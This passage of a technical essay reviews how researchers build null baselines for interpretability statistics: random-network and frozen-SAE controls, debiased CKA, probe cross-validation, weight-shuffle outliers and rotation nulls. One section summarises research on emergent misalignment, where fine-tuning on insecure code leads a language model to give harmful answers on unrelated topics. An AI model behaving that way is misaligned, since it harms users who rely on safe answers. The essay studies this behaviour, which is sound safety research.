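Language is an extreme example. Each position in a text holds exactly one token, so before any computation z can have a single non-zero entry. Even if the embeddings are random, "papers" has the same vector every time it occurs. Transformers add each layer's output to a running total, which helps that vector persist into later layers. The SAEs for Pythia-6.9B have about 262,000 features, more than enough to give each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary its own feature.

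The other explanation is that random networks create sparse structure themselves. To test this, Heap and colleagues compared Gaussian noise with artificial data generated from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. As expected, SAEs described the artificial data much more sparsely than the noise at the same accuracy. The gap nearly closed after both data sets passed through a small random network. Word vectors from GloVe, an older method for representing words, also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network.

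The researchers leave open which mechanism dominates. The first seems more likely for the interpretability scores. Sparsity that a network creates from noise would make reconstruction easier, but it wouldn't explain why the features line up with particular words.

### Randomising the sparse autoencoder

A related approach keeps the trained network and randomises part of the tool used to study it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this with SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how strongly each feature is active for a given input, and a decoder, which stores the features' directions. If training these parts discovers real features, an SAE with random parts should do much worse.

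They built three baselines:

- The frozen decoder gives every feature a random direction that never changes. The encoder still learns when to activate each feature.
- The frozen encoder uses random weights to decide which inputs activate each feature. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and lets each one move, as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stays at or above 0.8.

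The abstract reports that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Sparse probing selects the feature that best separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately that feature alone classifies them. Causal editing transfers feature activations from one word to another, for instance from "Tokyo" to "Paris". After a good edit, the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language Parisians speak. The score averages how well the edit changes the chosen attribute and how well it preserves the others.

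The full results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show that these pairs come from different baselines. The SAEs are BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features, of which 160 are active on average.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

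No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder came close on probing but did much worse on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Across two models, three layers and two types of SAE, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each version had only three random seeds, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two versions perform equally well.

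The editing score should be compared with its own null. An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, the average of complete failure on the chosen attribute and complete success on the others. In layer 19 of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.52, including the trained SAEs. One frozen decoder for Llama-3-8B had an explained variance of zero and probing accuracy at chance (0.50), yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for its trained counterpart. Baselines match trained SAEs in these layers mainly because editing barely works for either. The result for layer 12 of Gemma is more informative, because only the soft-frozen decoder performed comparably to the trained SAEs there.

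But the soft-frozen decoder isn't really random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature has a chance of about 10⁻³¹⁶ of lying within the permitted region around any of the starting directions. That is correct, but a decoder direction can turn a long way towards a feature without reaching it. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 to a perpendicular direction, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. The frozen encoder is the harder test for interpretability, since it fixes at random which inputs tend to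 activate each feature. Only about 30% of its features could be explained well enough to predict their activity with more than 70% accuracy, whereas the fully trained SAE averaged 90%.

The result on sparse probing survives these objections. A dictionary of 73,728 random directions contains single features that classify texts nearly as well as the best features of a trained SAE. This is probably because the test selects the best of a very large number of candidates and a trained encoder can compensate for random directions.

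Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE reached an explained variance of about 0.71. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, largely the most common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200.

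In this experiment, the SAE fails to find structure that is present, despite a respectable reconstruction. This is the opposite of the error that a null checks for. The experiment may exaggerate the problem for real models, because it has one active feature for every five dimensions, whereas the SAEs for Gemma use about one for every 14. Still, it shows that an SAE can explain 71% of the variance and miss nearly all the features.

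*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, like the paper by Heap and colleagues, reached a more cautious conclusion in revision. The abstract of the first version ended with the claim that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The current abstract claims only that existing metrics can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

SAE researchers don't appear to have published a direct reply to the frozen baselines. The closest is a separate audit of SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs, in Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. Chanin found two metrics unfit for use at their usual settings, but Korznikov and colleagues relied on neither. The other metrics varied more between repeated evaluations of the same SAE, and distinguished less well between better and worse SAEs, than researchers had assumed. That favours the cautious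 version of the conclusion, since a noisy metric can make a good SAE and a poor one look alike.

### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

Random networks can also show when a method of analysis is too flexible. Causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The researcher learns a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, swaps one variable between two inputs, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Most studies allow only linear maps.

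In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) removed that restriction and proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. In their experiments, such maps achieved a perfect match on randomly initialised language models that couldn't do the task, because the map itself performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

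Randomising the network exposes the problem more directly than shuffling the labels would, because the swaps follow a real algorithm and the map has real regularities to learn. It also suggests a practical limit on the maps, which should be too simple to succeed on an untrained copy of the model.

### Scale, seeds and the hypothesis under test

Studies with random networks rarely produce a null distribution. Heap and colleagues used five random seeds to estimate uncertainty, and only for the smallest Pythia model. If those five were treated as draws from a null, the p-value could not be lower than 1/6. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 random networks, each with its own SAE. Korznikov and colleagues report 12 hours of computing for one SAE, so 19 would take nine and a half days for a single layer, whereas permuting the inputs takes milliseconds. A few seeds are enough when the gap between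 trained and random networks is large compared with the variation among random ones, but they are much less useful for the small gaps in dispute here.

Comparing a trained network with randomly initialised ones differs from a permutation test in a way that more seeds wouldn't change. When a researcher shuffles labels, the null hypothesis that the labels are unrelated to the activations may well be true, but nobody believes that a trained network's weights are a random draw from the distribution used to initialise them. A large difference from random networks therefore shows that the statistic responds to something training changed, which needn't be the structure the researcher has in mind.

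Scale is the most obvious alternative explanation for a difference between a trained network and a randomised one. Heap and colleagues found that re-randomised networks resembled the trained model more closely than the Step 0 network did, especially in the total size of the SAE's activations in larger models. They suggest this is because training changes the size of the weights and their re-randomisation preserves the trained size. A researcher who compared the trained model only with Step 0 could mistake this difference in scale for learned structure. Some researchers object similarly to using gradients at random weights as a null, because they consider those gradients too large.

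Matching the variance of the weights doesn't fully solve this. A 512 × 512 matrix of noise with variance 1, plus one learned direction of strength 100, has a largest singular value of about 105. Gaussian noise with the same overall variance has a largest singular value of about 46, so the re-randomised layer stretches its input less than half as much along its strongest direction. Shuffling the weights, as in the work on clusterability, preserves every individual value but changes the spectrum in much the same way. A stricter null would keep each matrix's singular values and randomise only the singular vectors.

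Adebayo and colleagues' other test offers a different remedy. They trained small image classifiers on randomly permuted labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared these networks' saliency maps with those of normally trained ones. Both kinds of network were trained, so their weights had the same opportunity to grow, but only the normally trained ones had a real relation between images and labels to learn. Each draw from the null requires a full training run, which is practical for a classifier of handwritten digits but not for most researchers who study large language models.

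## Whether the formulas hold at the sizes in use

Formulas and shuffling are often two ways to get the same null distribution, so researchers can check whether they agree in each case by computing both. In the comparisons below, the matrices were usually large enough for the formula to hold. It failed when data points depended on each other or when a few entries were far larger than the rest, and a larger matrix doesn't necessarily fix either problem.

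### Removing the chance level by algebra

The chance level of CKA rises with the width of the layers. Permutation measures this level, but algebra can also remove it. Let K_ij be the dot product of the activations for inputs i and j in one network, and L_ij the same quantity in the other. The numerator of CKA is the sum of K_ij × L_ij over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself.

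Nearly all of the chance level comes from comparing inputs with themselves. The product for an input paired with itself is one squared length times another, so it is always positive. If the networks are unrelated, the products for two different inputs are negative about as often as positive, and they largely cancel. With 1,024 inputs and two 768-dimensional layers of noise with variance 1, the 1,024 products of inputs paired with themselves add up to about 604 million, while the million or so other products typically add up to about one million, positive or negative.

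Debiased CKA leaves those products out and makes a small adjustment for the centring of the data. Its average over all ways of pairing the inputs is exactly zero, for any distribution of activations and any number of inputs above three. Murphy and colleagues recommended a correction of this kind in 2024, and Gröger and colleagues found that their own permutation correction closely matches it. This is expected, because the formula is the average of the permutation null, worked out in advance. The formula doesn't supply a 95% threshold or account for a search over layers, which mattered more than width in the dispute over converging representations.

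A similar method works for the distance between two groups of activations. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) measured how far apart language models place sentences about different groups of people, such as men and women. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which expresses the difference between two group means in units of the spread within the groups. Sampling error always leaves some difference between the means, even in pure noise. With 300 noise samples in 768 dimensions, the usual estimate was 3.24 when the true distance was zero. Hai and Li instead estimated the difference separately in two halves of the data and multiplied the two estimates. The errors in the halves are independent, so their product is zero on average, and the estimated distance fell to 0.50.

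### Effective dimension

The formula for effective dimension is accurate for a different reason. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, use it to measure how much independent information a benchmark provides. Their data are test results rather than activations, with a row for each of T tasks, a column for each of N AI models and a 1 wherever the model passed the task. After subtracting each task's average, they compute the same effective dimension that sets the CKA baseline. In terms of the table's singular values σᵢ, it is

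(Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴.

If the entries are independent noise with variance 1, the expected value of Σσᵢ² is TN and that of Σσᵢ⁴ is about TN(T + N). Dividing the square of the first by the second gives the null value

TN / (T + N).

For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks with results for 134 AI agents, the formula gives a null effective dimension of 105.7, and the observed value is 7.9. Sha and Zhao compared the formula with permutation nulls on 22 benchmarks, and the two agreed to within 10% on every one.

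The agreement holds even for a table of zeros and ones because the distribution of the entries hardly matters here. A more exact expression for the expected value of Σσᵢ⁴ is TN(T + N − 2 + κ), where κ is the average fourth power of an entry after scaling to mean 0 and variance 1. For normal noise κ is 3, for coin tosses it is 1, and for a task that 5% of agents pass it is about 18. These values are small compared with T + N, which is 634. Unequal variances have a larger effect. If half the tasks had a pass rate of 50% and the other half 5%, the null value would fall to about 96, still within 10% of the formula.

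Effective dimension averages over the whole spectrum, so an accurate formula for it doesn't show how many components are real. BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, has an effective dimension of 29 in one version, but only eight or nine of its components exceed a permutation null.

### Random directions

Another simple formula gives the overlap between random directions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied why training a language model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. For each of four subject areas, Nadaf found the four directions in the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that best captured the difference between a reckless and a cautious speaker. The resulting four-dimensional subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, where 1 means identical.

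On average, a random direction in d dimensions has k/d of its squared length inside any given k-dimensional subspace. This model's activations have 5,120 dimensions, so the expected overlap of two random four-dimensional subspaces is 4/5,120, or 0.00078. The observed overlap is 657 times as large.

The formula is exact for directions drawn uniformly from all 5,120 dimensions, but activations vary mostly along far fewer. If the differences between speakers occupied only 50 effective dimensions, the chance overlap would be 4/50, or 0.08, and the ratio would be about 6 instead of 657. One of Nadaf's results suggests that this matters. Directions from independently fine-tuned models had a similarity of 0.90, compared with an empirical null of 0.11. If these figures are cosines, the formula for uniformly random directions would give a typical value of 1/√5,120, or 0.014. The conclusion that the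 directions are related holds under either null, but the formula greatly exaggerates the margin.

The same calculation applies to directions in weight space. With P weights, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one has a standard deviation of P^(−1/2), or about 8 × 10⁻⁶ for 14 billion weights. Nadaf measured the cosine between various directions and the change in weights that most favours misaligned answers. A random direction had a cosine of 2.9 × 10⁻⁶, which is consistent with the formula if the experiment covered all the weights.

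However, this null is far too easy to beat, because every direction computed from real text had a cosine near 0.02, thousands of times the random value. The first training step on insecure code had a cosine of 0.0192, but a step on ordinary chat had 0.0233. Nadaf therefore relied on a comparison between insecure code and the same code presented as teaching material. The step on insecure code favoured misaligned answers more in 69% of 75 groups of prompts, although the difference was only about 7% of what the two steps had in common.

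### Dependence created by cross-validation

Probes show how a correct formula can fail because of the way researchers use it. Hai and Li trained probes to tell which demographic group a sentence came from, using six language models and four attributes (gender, race, religion and age). They scored each probe by its AUROC. If the scores are unrelated to the labels, the AUROC has mean 0.5 and variance

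σ₀² = (n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋),

where n₊ and n₋ are the sizes of the groups. This holds at any sample size, provided there are no ties, because it requires only that the labels are exchangeable given the scores. With 150 sentences in each group, σ₀ is 0.033, and a one-sided test at the 5% level requires an AUROC above about 0.555.

The formula assumes that the probe was fixed before anyone looked at the labels of the test sentences. Hai and Li instead used five-fold cross-validation, a common way to make the most of a small sample. They divided the sentences into five parts, trained a probe on four, scored the fifth, and repeated this until every sentence had a score. They ran this procedure with five different random divisions, or seeds, and averaged the results.

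An earlier version of Hai and Li's software treated the five seeds as independent measurements and divided σ₀ by √5. To check this, they ran the full procedure on noise with no information about the labels, usually 1,000 times per setting, and compared three versions of the test.

| Assumed standard deviation | AUROC needed with 300 sentences | Measured false-positive rate at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|
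| σ₀/√5 | 0.525 | 22% to 32% |
| σ₀ | 0.555 | 7% to 11% |
| 1.4σ₀ | 0.577 | 2% to 4% |

Treating the seeds as independent made false positives four to six times as common as intended. Each seed divides the same sentences differently, so if the labels happen to line up with the activations in this sample, all five seeds will show it, and averaging them won't remove the coincidence.

Even without this mistake, cross-validation increased the standard deviation of the AUROC to between 1.17 and 1.31 times σ₀ (middle row). When two similar sentences fall in different parts, each helps train the probe that scores the other. Both scores improve if the sentences happen to have the same label, and both get worse if their labels differ. The average AUROC stays near 0.5, but it varies more because each coincidence affects two scores. For a very simple probe that scores each sentence by its similarity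 to the labelled ones, this would increase the standard deviation by a factor of about √2, or 1.41.

These two effects account for the false positives almost exactly. In one setting with 300 sentences, the true standard deviation was 1.20σ₀. The threshold based on σ₀/√5 is 0.74σ₀ above chance, or 0.61 true standard deviations. A normal variable exceeds that level 27% of the time, and Hai and Li measured a false positive rate of 27.0%.

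Hai and Li chose the multiplier of 1.4 to cover the largest increase in any valid setting. With it, 162 of the 216 combinations of model, attribute and share of sentences that mention a group still showed a detectable signal. The stricter test removed only 14 others, all with at most 10% of sentences mentioning a group. But the multiplier was too small in a setting that they had deliberately made invalid by drawing 1,000 sentences from a pool of 680. Repeated sentences increased the standard deviation to 1.92σ₀, and the false-positive rate was 12% even with the multiplier. The rate was 37% for the version that treated seeds as independent.

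A larger sample doesn't solve the problem, because the increase was still 1.20 to 1.27 times with 1,000 sentences from an adequate pool. The multiplier is also specific to this procedure. With 300 sentences that all mentioned a group, the increase was 1.22 times in 64 dimensions and 1.31 times in 768, and some language models have several thousand dimensions. A researcher with a different probe or a wider layer should measure the multiplier again rather than reuse the 1.4.

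Hai and Li also derived a formula for the smallest share of informative sentences that a test can detect. In simulations, the actual limit was 2 to 2.5 times as high, because the formula applies to the best possible probe, while researchers have to learn a probe from limited data. The formula can still rule out a sample that is too small, but it can't show that a sample is large enough.

### Large weights that survive a shuffle

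Shuffling can also produce a null distribution that differs from the formula. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) shuffle all the entries of a trained weight matrix, fit the Marchenko-Pastur law to the shuffled spectrum and count the eigenvalues well beyond its edge. They call these eigenvalues correlation traps and interpret them as a sign of overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. Martin, who also worked on the phases of training described earlier, wrote WeightWatcher, the software that does this, and lists a consultancy, Calculation Consulting, as his affiliation.

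It may seem that these eigenvalues shouldn't exist, since shuffling destroys any correlation between the entries. But the law also assumes that no entry is enormous. Suppose an N × M matrix contains noise with standard deviation σ, apart from one entry of size a. A matrix that is zero everywhere except for that entry has a single nonzero singular value, which is also a. The layer therefore consists of noise plus one component of strength a. By Martin and Mahoney's condition for a learned direction, the component produces an outlier if

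a > σ(NM)^(1/4).

For a 200 × 200 layer, the threshold is about 14σ. Shuffling moves the entry but doesn't change its size, so the outlier remains. With a = 20σ, the largest singular value is about 30σ, which is above the noise edge of 28.3σ.

Prakash and Martin prove a weaker version in an appendix, showing that an outlier must appear if a exceeds σ(√N + √M), which is 28.3σ for the same layer. Their proof uses the fact that the largest singular value of a matrix is at least as large as any of its entries. The condition is sufficient, but for a square matrix it is twice as strict as necessary. They also describe this threshold as the exact point at which a component separates from the noise, confusing the noise edge with the detection threshold, as Ettori and colleagues did.

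An entry of 14σ is much larger than ordinary noise would produce. The largest of 40,000 weights would typically be about 4σ if they were normally distributed and about 7.5σ if they followed a Laplace distribution. But trained networks can contain weights this large. In a network that Prakash and Martin trained to read handwritten digits, one weight in the first layer reached −14.78. The initial weights in that layer had a standard deviation of about 0.16, and a single entry in its 200 × 784 matrix produces an outlier if it exceeds about 20σ. This weight would have exceeded that threshold even if the standard deviation had tripled during training.

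Several smaller entries can have the same effect. In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) describe this as the more common cause. If a 200 × 200 layer has 20 entries of size 10σ, a shuffle puts an average of about two pairs in the same row or column. Two such entries in one row act together as a component of strength √2 × 10σ, or 14.1σ, right at the threshold. The number of outliers can therefore change slightly between shuffles, as Prakash and Martin observed.

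The name "correlation trap" is misleading, because an outlier that survives shuffling reflects the sizes of the entries rather than correlations between them. To test whether the arrangement of the weights contains structure, a researcher should compare the original spectrum with the shuffled one, including its outliers. Comparing the shuffled spectrum with the formula tests whether some weights are unusually large.

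### Outliers and overfitting

Unusually large weights could still be a useful warning of overfitting. Prakash and Martin tested this on grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. They kept training well past that point, until accuracy on new examples fell again while training accuracy stayed almost perfect.

The digit network trained on 1,000 images for 10 million steps. Its shuffled weights had no outliers at 100,000 steps or at around one million, when its test accuracy peaked. By the end, its first layer had 7.5 outliers on average and its second had one, and test accuracy had fallen to about 50%. A small transformer trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, showed the same pattern. Its test accuracy averaged 40% in the early phase, 97% in the middle and 68% in the late phase, and its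 matrices averaged 0, 0 and 4.9 outliers. The February paper's abstract describes these declines as a collapse to chance. This is an exaggeration, because chance is 10% for digits and below 1% for this addition task.

The later paper adds a GPT-2-style transformer trained on artificial facts, in which outliers again appeared as test accuracy declined. It also reports a version of the digit experiment with rescaled weights. Outliers still appeared only in the late phase, which is fairly good evidence that they don't simply reflect the overall size of the weights.

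The evidence that outliers indicate harmful overfitting is weaker. Outliers and overfitting both appeared after very long training, so one could accompany the other without causing it. When Prakash and Martin added weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the digit network lost only a little accuracy but still had two outliers in one layer and one in the other. They also replaced individual outlying components with random vectors. This usually lowered accuracy further or made little difference, whereas removing a cause of overfitting should usually raise accuracy. They call an outlier harmful if replacing it changes test accuracy in either direction, so a component that the network needs would also count.

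They also found many outliers in OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They suggest that these models may be overfitted, but acknowledge that the counts don't establish harmful behaviour. That caution is right, because counting outliers doesn't show which large weights a model needs and which damage it.

### The costs of permutation

These failures are good reasons to compute a null rather than derive it, but a computed null also has limits. One is that K shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/(K + 1). Nadaf explains that a reported p-value of 10⁻⁴ is the limit of a test with 10,000 permutations, not an estimate.

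The p-values above this limit are also noisy. If the true p-value is 0.05 and a researcher uses 200 shuffles, the result will usually fall between 0.025 and 0.085. Estimating a p-value of 0.001 with a standard error of 10% takes about 100,000 shuffles. The test is still valid, because the formula with the added one allows for this noise, but two researchers with the same data can reach different conclusions.

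More shuffles reduce the noise but take more computation. For Hai and Li's probes, a permutation test would have to repeat the whole cross-validation, fitting 25 probes, for every shuffle. With 199 shuffles for each of their 216 combinations, that would be more than a million probes. Measuring how much cross-validation widens the null in a few representative settings, as they did, takes much less computation.

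Another remedy is to fit a smooth curve to the shuffled values and read the p-value from its tail. Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, do this for recordings of electrical activity from the brain. They had 121 people listen to a story, reconstructed features of the speech from the recordings and correlated each reconstruction with the real feature. For the null, they recommend pairing the recordings with the wrong parts of the story. They then apply the Fisher transform,

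z = ½ log((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which makes the distribution of a correlation r closer to normal, and fit a normal distribution to the results. They report accurate significance levels from only three to five minutes of data.

This approach takes the shape of the null from theory and its width from the data. A textbook formula would get the width wrong. Geirnaert and colleagues included a speech signal restricted to 1–1.1 Hz, and its correlations were among the highest although it carries almost no information about speech. A five-second window contains 40 samples, and if they were independent, the correlation would have a standard deviation of about 0.16. But a signal in such a narrow band is nearly a pure wave, and the correlation between two pure waves of the same frequency with random timing has a standard deviation of about 0.7.

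Fitting a curve to the null distribution saves a lot of computation when the assumed shape is right. Suppose the null is normal and a researcher wants to estimate its 99.9th percentile from 500 shuffles. Reading the percentile from the sorted values gives a standard error of about 0.42 standard deviations, and fitting a normal curve reduces this to 0.11. Matching that precision without the curve would take about 15 times as many shuffles.

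When the fitted curve has the wrong shape, the p-value can be off by orders of magnitude, particularly for statistics such as the largest difference over thousands of features. Maxima often follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer upper tail than the normal. If the observed maximum is five standard deviations above the average of the shuffled maxima, a normal curve gives a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ and a Gumbel curve gives about 9 × 10⁻⁴. 200 shuffles are usually too few to show which curve is right that far into the tail. The counted p-value of 1/201 is larger than both, but it doesn't depend on the choice of curve.

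## What a shuffle should leave intact

An accurate null distribution can still be the wrong comparison. A free shuffle, which allows any order, destroys the claimed structure together with simpler structure that nobody disputes, such as the resemblance between neighbouring sentences of a text. A statistic may then exceed the null values because of the simpler structure alone. Researchers can restrict the shuffle to preserve the simpler structure. But if the shuffle preserves too much, the shuffled data also contain the claimed structure, and the test can't detect even a real effect.

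### Random data that match the known features

Neuroscientists faced this choice when they began recording many neurons at once. In *Structure in neural population recordings*, Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) examined whether patterns reported for whole populations, such as rotating activity in the motor cortex, are by-products of simpler features. Li's commentary on their work, *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits*, lists three such features: the tuning of single neurons, the correlation of firing rates over time and the correlation between neurons.

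A recording of this kind is a three-way table of T time points, N neurons and C conditions, such as different arm movements. Elsayed and Cunningham generate random tables with the same means as the real one and the same three covariance matrices, across times, neurons and conditions. In every other respect the tables are as random as possible. Under these constraints the most random distribution is a normal one, and sampling from it is simple. Take one eigenvector from each covariance matrix, multiply them together to form a pattern, and give the pattern a random normal weight with variance

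1 / (aᵢ + bⱼ + cₖ).

The method repeats this for every combination of eigenvectors i, j and k, then adds up the patterns and the means. The numbers a, b and c are solved so that the three covariance matrices match on average.

These constraints leave most of the data free to vary. With 50 time points, 100 neurons and 30 conditions, the table has 150,000 entries, but the three matrices contain only 6,790 distinct numbers.

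Elsayed and Cunningham applied the method to published findings from the prefrontal and motor cortex. A simple dynamical system fitted the motor cortex data better than it fitted the matched random data, so the three kinds of correlation don't explain that finding. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* used the same control for a model of how neurons respond when a sound stops, and that model also fitted the real data significantly better. Without the control, a good fit would have been weak evidence, because many models fit smooth, correlated data well.

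*Neural Population Dynamics Underlying Expected Value Computation*, a study of how neurons represent the probability and size of a reward, compared a full shuffle with a partial one. After the full shuffle, directions pointed everywhere. The partial shuffle kept the time course of the activity and occasionally produced faint patterns of the kind under study.

### Paths that change slowly

Training produces ordered data too. Researchers save a network's weights at regular intervals, find the principal components of the saved copies and plot the path along the first two. Most of the variance usually lies in these two components, and the path is a smooth curve. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a random walk produces much the same result, so these features don't by themselves show that training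 follows a simple route through a few dimensions.

In a random walk, each position is the previous position plus a random step with mean zero. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, different steps are almost perpendicular. The dot product of the positions at times s and t is then proportional to the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of s and t. After centring, the principal components of such a walk follow cosine waves over time, cos(πkt/n) for component k of an n-step walk, and the share of variance in component k approaches

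6 / (π²k²).

The first component therefore accounts for 61% of the variance, the second for 15% and the first twelve together for 95%. Plotting the first against the second gives a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results matched the predicted curves very closely.

Column shuffling is badly wrong here because positions at neighbouring times resemble each other, so they are not exchangeable. If we shuffle each coordinate of that simulated walk over time, the largest component explains only about 0.2% of the variance. Using parallel analysis, we would then count more than a dozen components as real, although the path's only structure is that each position lies near the previous one.

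The steps of a random walk are exchangeable, which suggests a better null, in which a researcher shuffles the steps between saved copies and adds them up again. This keeps the start, the end and every step, and changes only their order. This null is still only approximate for real training, because momentum, a standard method that carries part of each update into the next, makes successive steps similar.

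Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also compared their theory with the training of a linear model on CIFAR-10 and of ResNet-50, a much larger image classifier. The variances resembled those of a random walk with drift, a constant push in one direction. In a long walk, the drift becomes the first principal component and the others behave as they would without it. A smooth, apparently low-dimensional training path is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond drift and noise.

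The right null changes again if training pulls the weights towards a minimum. Suppose each step moves the walk back by a fraction α of its distance from the minimum and adds a random step of length 1. In many dimensions, the walk settles at a distance of about 1/√(α(2 − α)) from the minimum, or about 7 for α = 0.01, and keeps moving at that distance. Over a long enough period, its variance spreads across many components, so finding two or three dominant components would be more surprising than in a free random walk.

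### Rotating a recording

In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) extended the dispute over converging representations to brain activity, and had to deal with slow change. Six people watched episodes of a television comedy while researchers recorded their EEG, the electrical activity at the scalp. Waehner and colleagues cut the recordings into windows of 5 to 10 seconds and passed them through 14 networks trained on EEG. They compared these networks with each other, and with vision and language models that received the matching scenes and captions.

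The permutation null of Gröger and colleagues would pair the windows at random. But successive windows of the recording resemble each other, as do successive scenes of the programme. Two networks can therefore agree on which windows are neighbours because the recording and the programme both change slowly.

Waehner and colleagues instead rotate one network's sequence of activations against the other's. A shift of d windows gives

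c_d(Y)[i] = Y[(i − d) mod n],

so each window moves d places along and those that fall off the end return to the start. Neighbouring windows stay neighbours except at the join. The autocorrelation, or similarity between windows a given time apart, is therefore almost unchanged, while the pairing between the two networks is wrong everywhere.

Suppose that in both networks the four nearest neighbours of every window are the two before it and the two after it. With k = 4, the mKNN score is 1 even if the networks have nothing else in common. A free permutation would reduce the score to about 4/(n − 1), so the real score would look like overwhelming evidence of a shared representation. A rotation would leave the score at almost 1, so the real score would not stand out from the null distribution.

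The restricted null changed the interpretation of one trend. The mKNN score between the vision model DINOv2 and a family of EEG models called FEMBA rose with the size of the EEG model, but the scores after rotation rose at a similar rate. All but one of the comparisons still exceeded the null, so the similarity was real, but the margin did not consistently grow with size. Waehner and colleagues didn't run a free permutation for comparison. With k = 5 and FEMBA's 2,160 windows, its chance level for one pair of layers would be 5/2,159, or 0.0023, whatever the model, so almost the whole rise would have counted as convergence.

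Comparisons among the EEG models did better against the rotated null. All 78 pairs from different families exceeded it on mKNN, and 75 did on CKA. This is less surprising, because both models in each pair received the same recordings. Their similarity could also come from something slow and uninteresting, such as electrodes drying out over the session, because rotation misaligns that too.

CKA between EEG and language models was fairly consistently higher when the EEG model better captured standard properties of the signal, but mKNN did not show this trend. Gröger and colleagues had found the opposite pattern for vision and language. The new result comes from only 14 EEG models and six viewers, which is too little evidence to settle the dispute.

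Rotation assumes that the series behaves the same way throughout, so that joining its end to its start does no harm. A shift of only one window leaves most scenes close to their correct place, so some of the null scores contain part of the real alignment, which makes the test slightly conservative. The number of possible shifts also limits the p-value, which can't be lower than 1/1,080 with 1,080 windows.

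### Tokens from the same document

Tokens from the same document resemble each other. Suppose a researcher takes 100 tokens from each of ten news articles and ten short stories, and compares a neuron's mean activation on the two kinds of text. The neuron does not respond to the kind of text. Its activations have variance 1, of which 0.2 comes from differences between documents and 0.8 from differences between tokens within a document.

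A free shuffle of the 2,000 labels treats the tokens as independent. It gives the difference of means a standard deviation of

√(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) = 0.045,

so a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis when the difference exceeds 0.088. But each group contains only ten documents, and the real standard deviation is

√(2 × (0.2/10 + 0.8/1,000)) = 0.204.

About 67% of the time, the difference exceeds 0.088 and the test falsely detects a news neuron. Taking 1,000 tokens from each document raises the false positive rate to 89%, because the shuffled null becomes narrower while the differences between documents remain.

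The correct procedure is to shuffle whole documents. The researcher reassigns the labels "news" and "story" among the 20 documents, and all tokens in a document share one label. There are 184,756 ways to do this, more than enough for a null distribution. The resulting null has roughly the right width because each shuffled data set contains the same documents, intact. But the difference must now reach about 0.4 to be significant, and only more documents will lower that threshold by much.

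If the label varies within documents, the researcher should shuffle it within each document instead. Suppose the researcher is testing whether the neuron responds to nouns. In the news articles, 40% of tokens are nouns and the neuron's mean activation is 0.5, while in the stories 20% are nouns and the mean is 0. Within every document, nouns and other words have the same mean. Pooling the tokens gives nouns a mean of 0.33 and other words 0.21, because two thirds of the nouns come from news. Shuffling the labels across all documents gives p ≈ 0.02 for this difference. Shuffling them within each document preserves its number of nouns, so the null distribution centres on 0.12 instead of zero and the observed difference is typical. If neighbouring tokens also resemble each other, the researcher can rotate the labels within each document.

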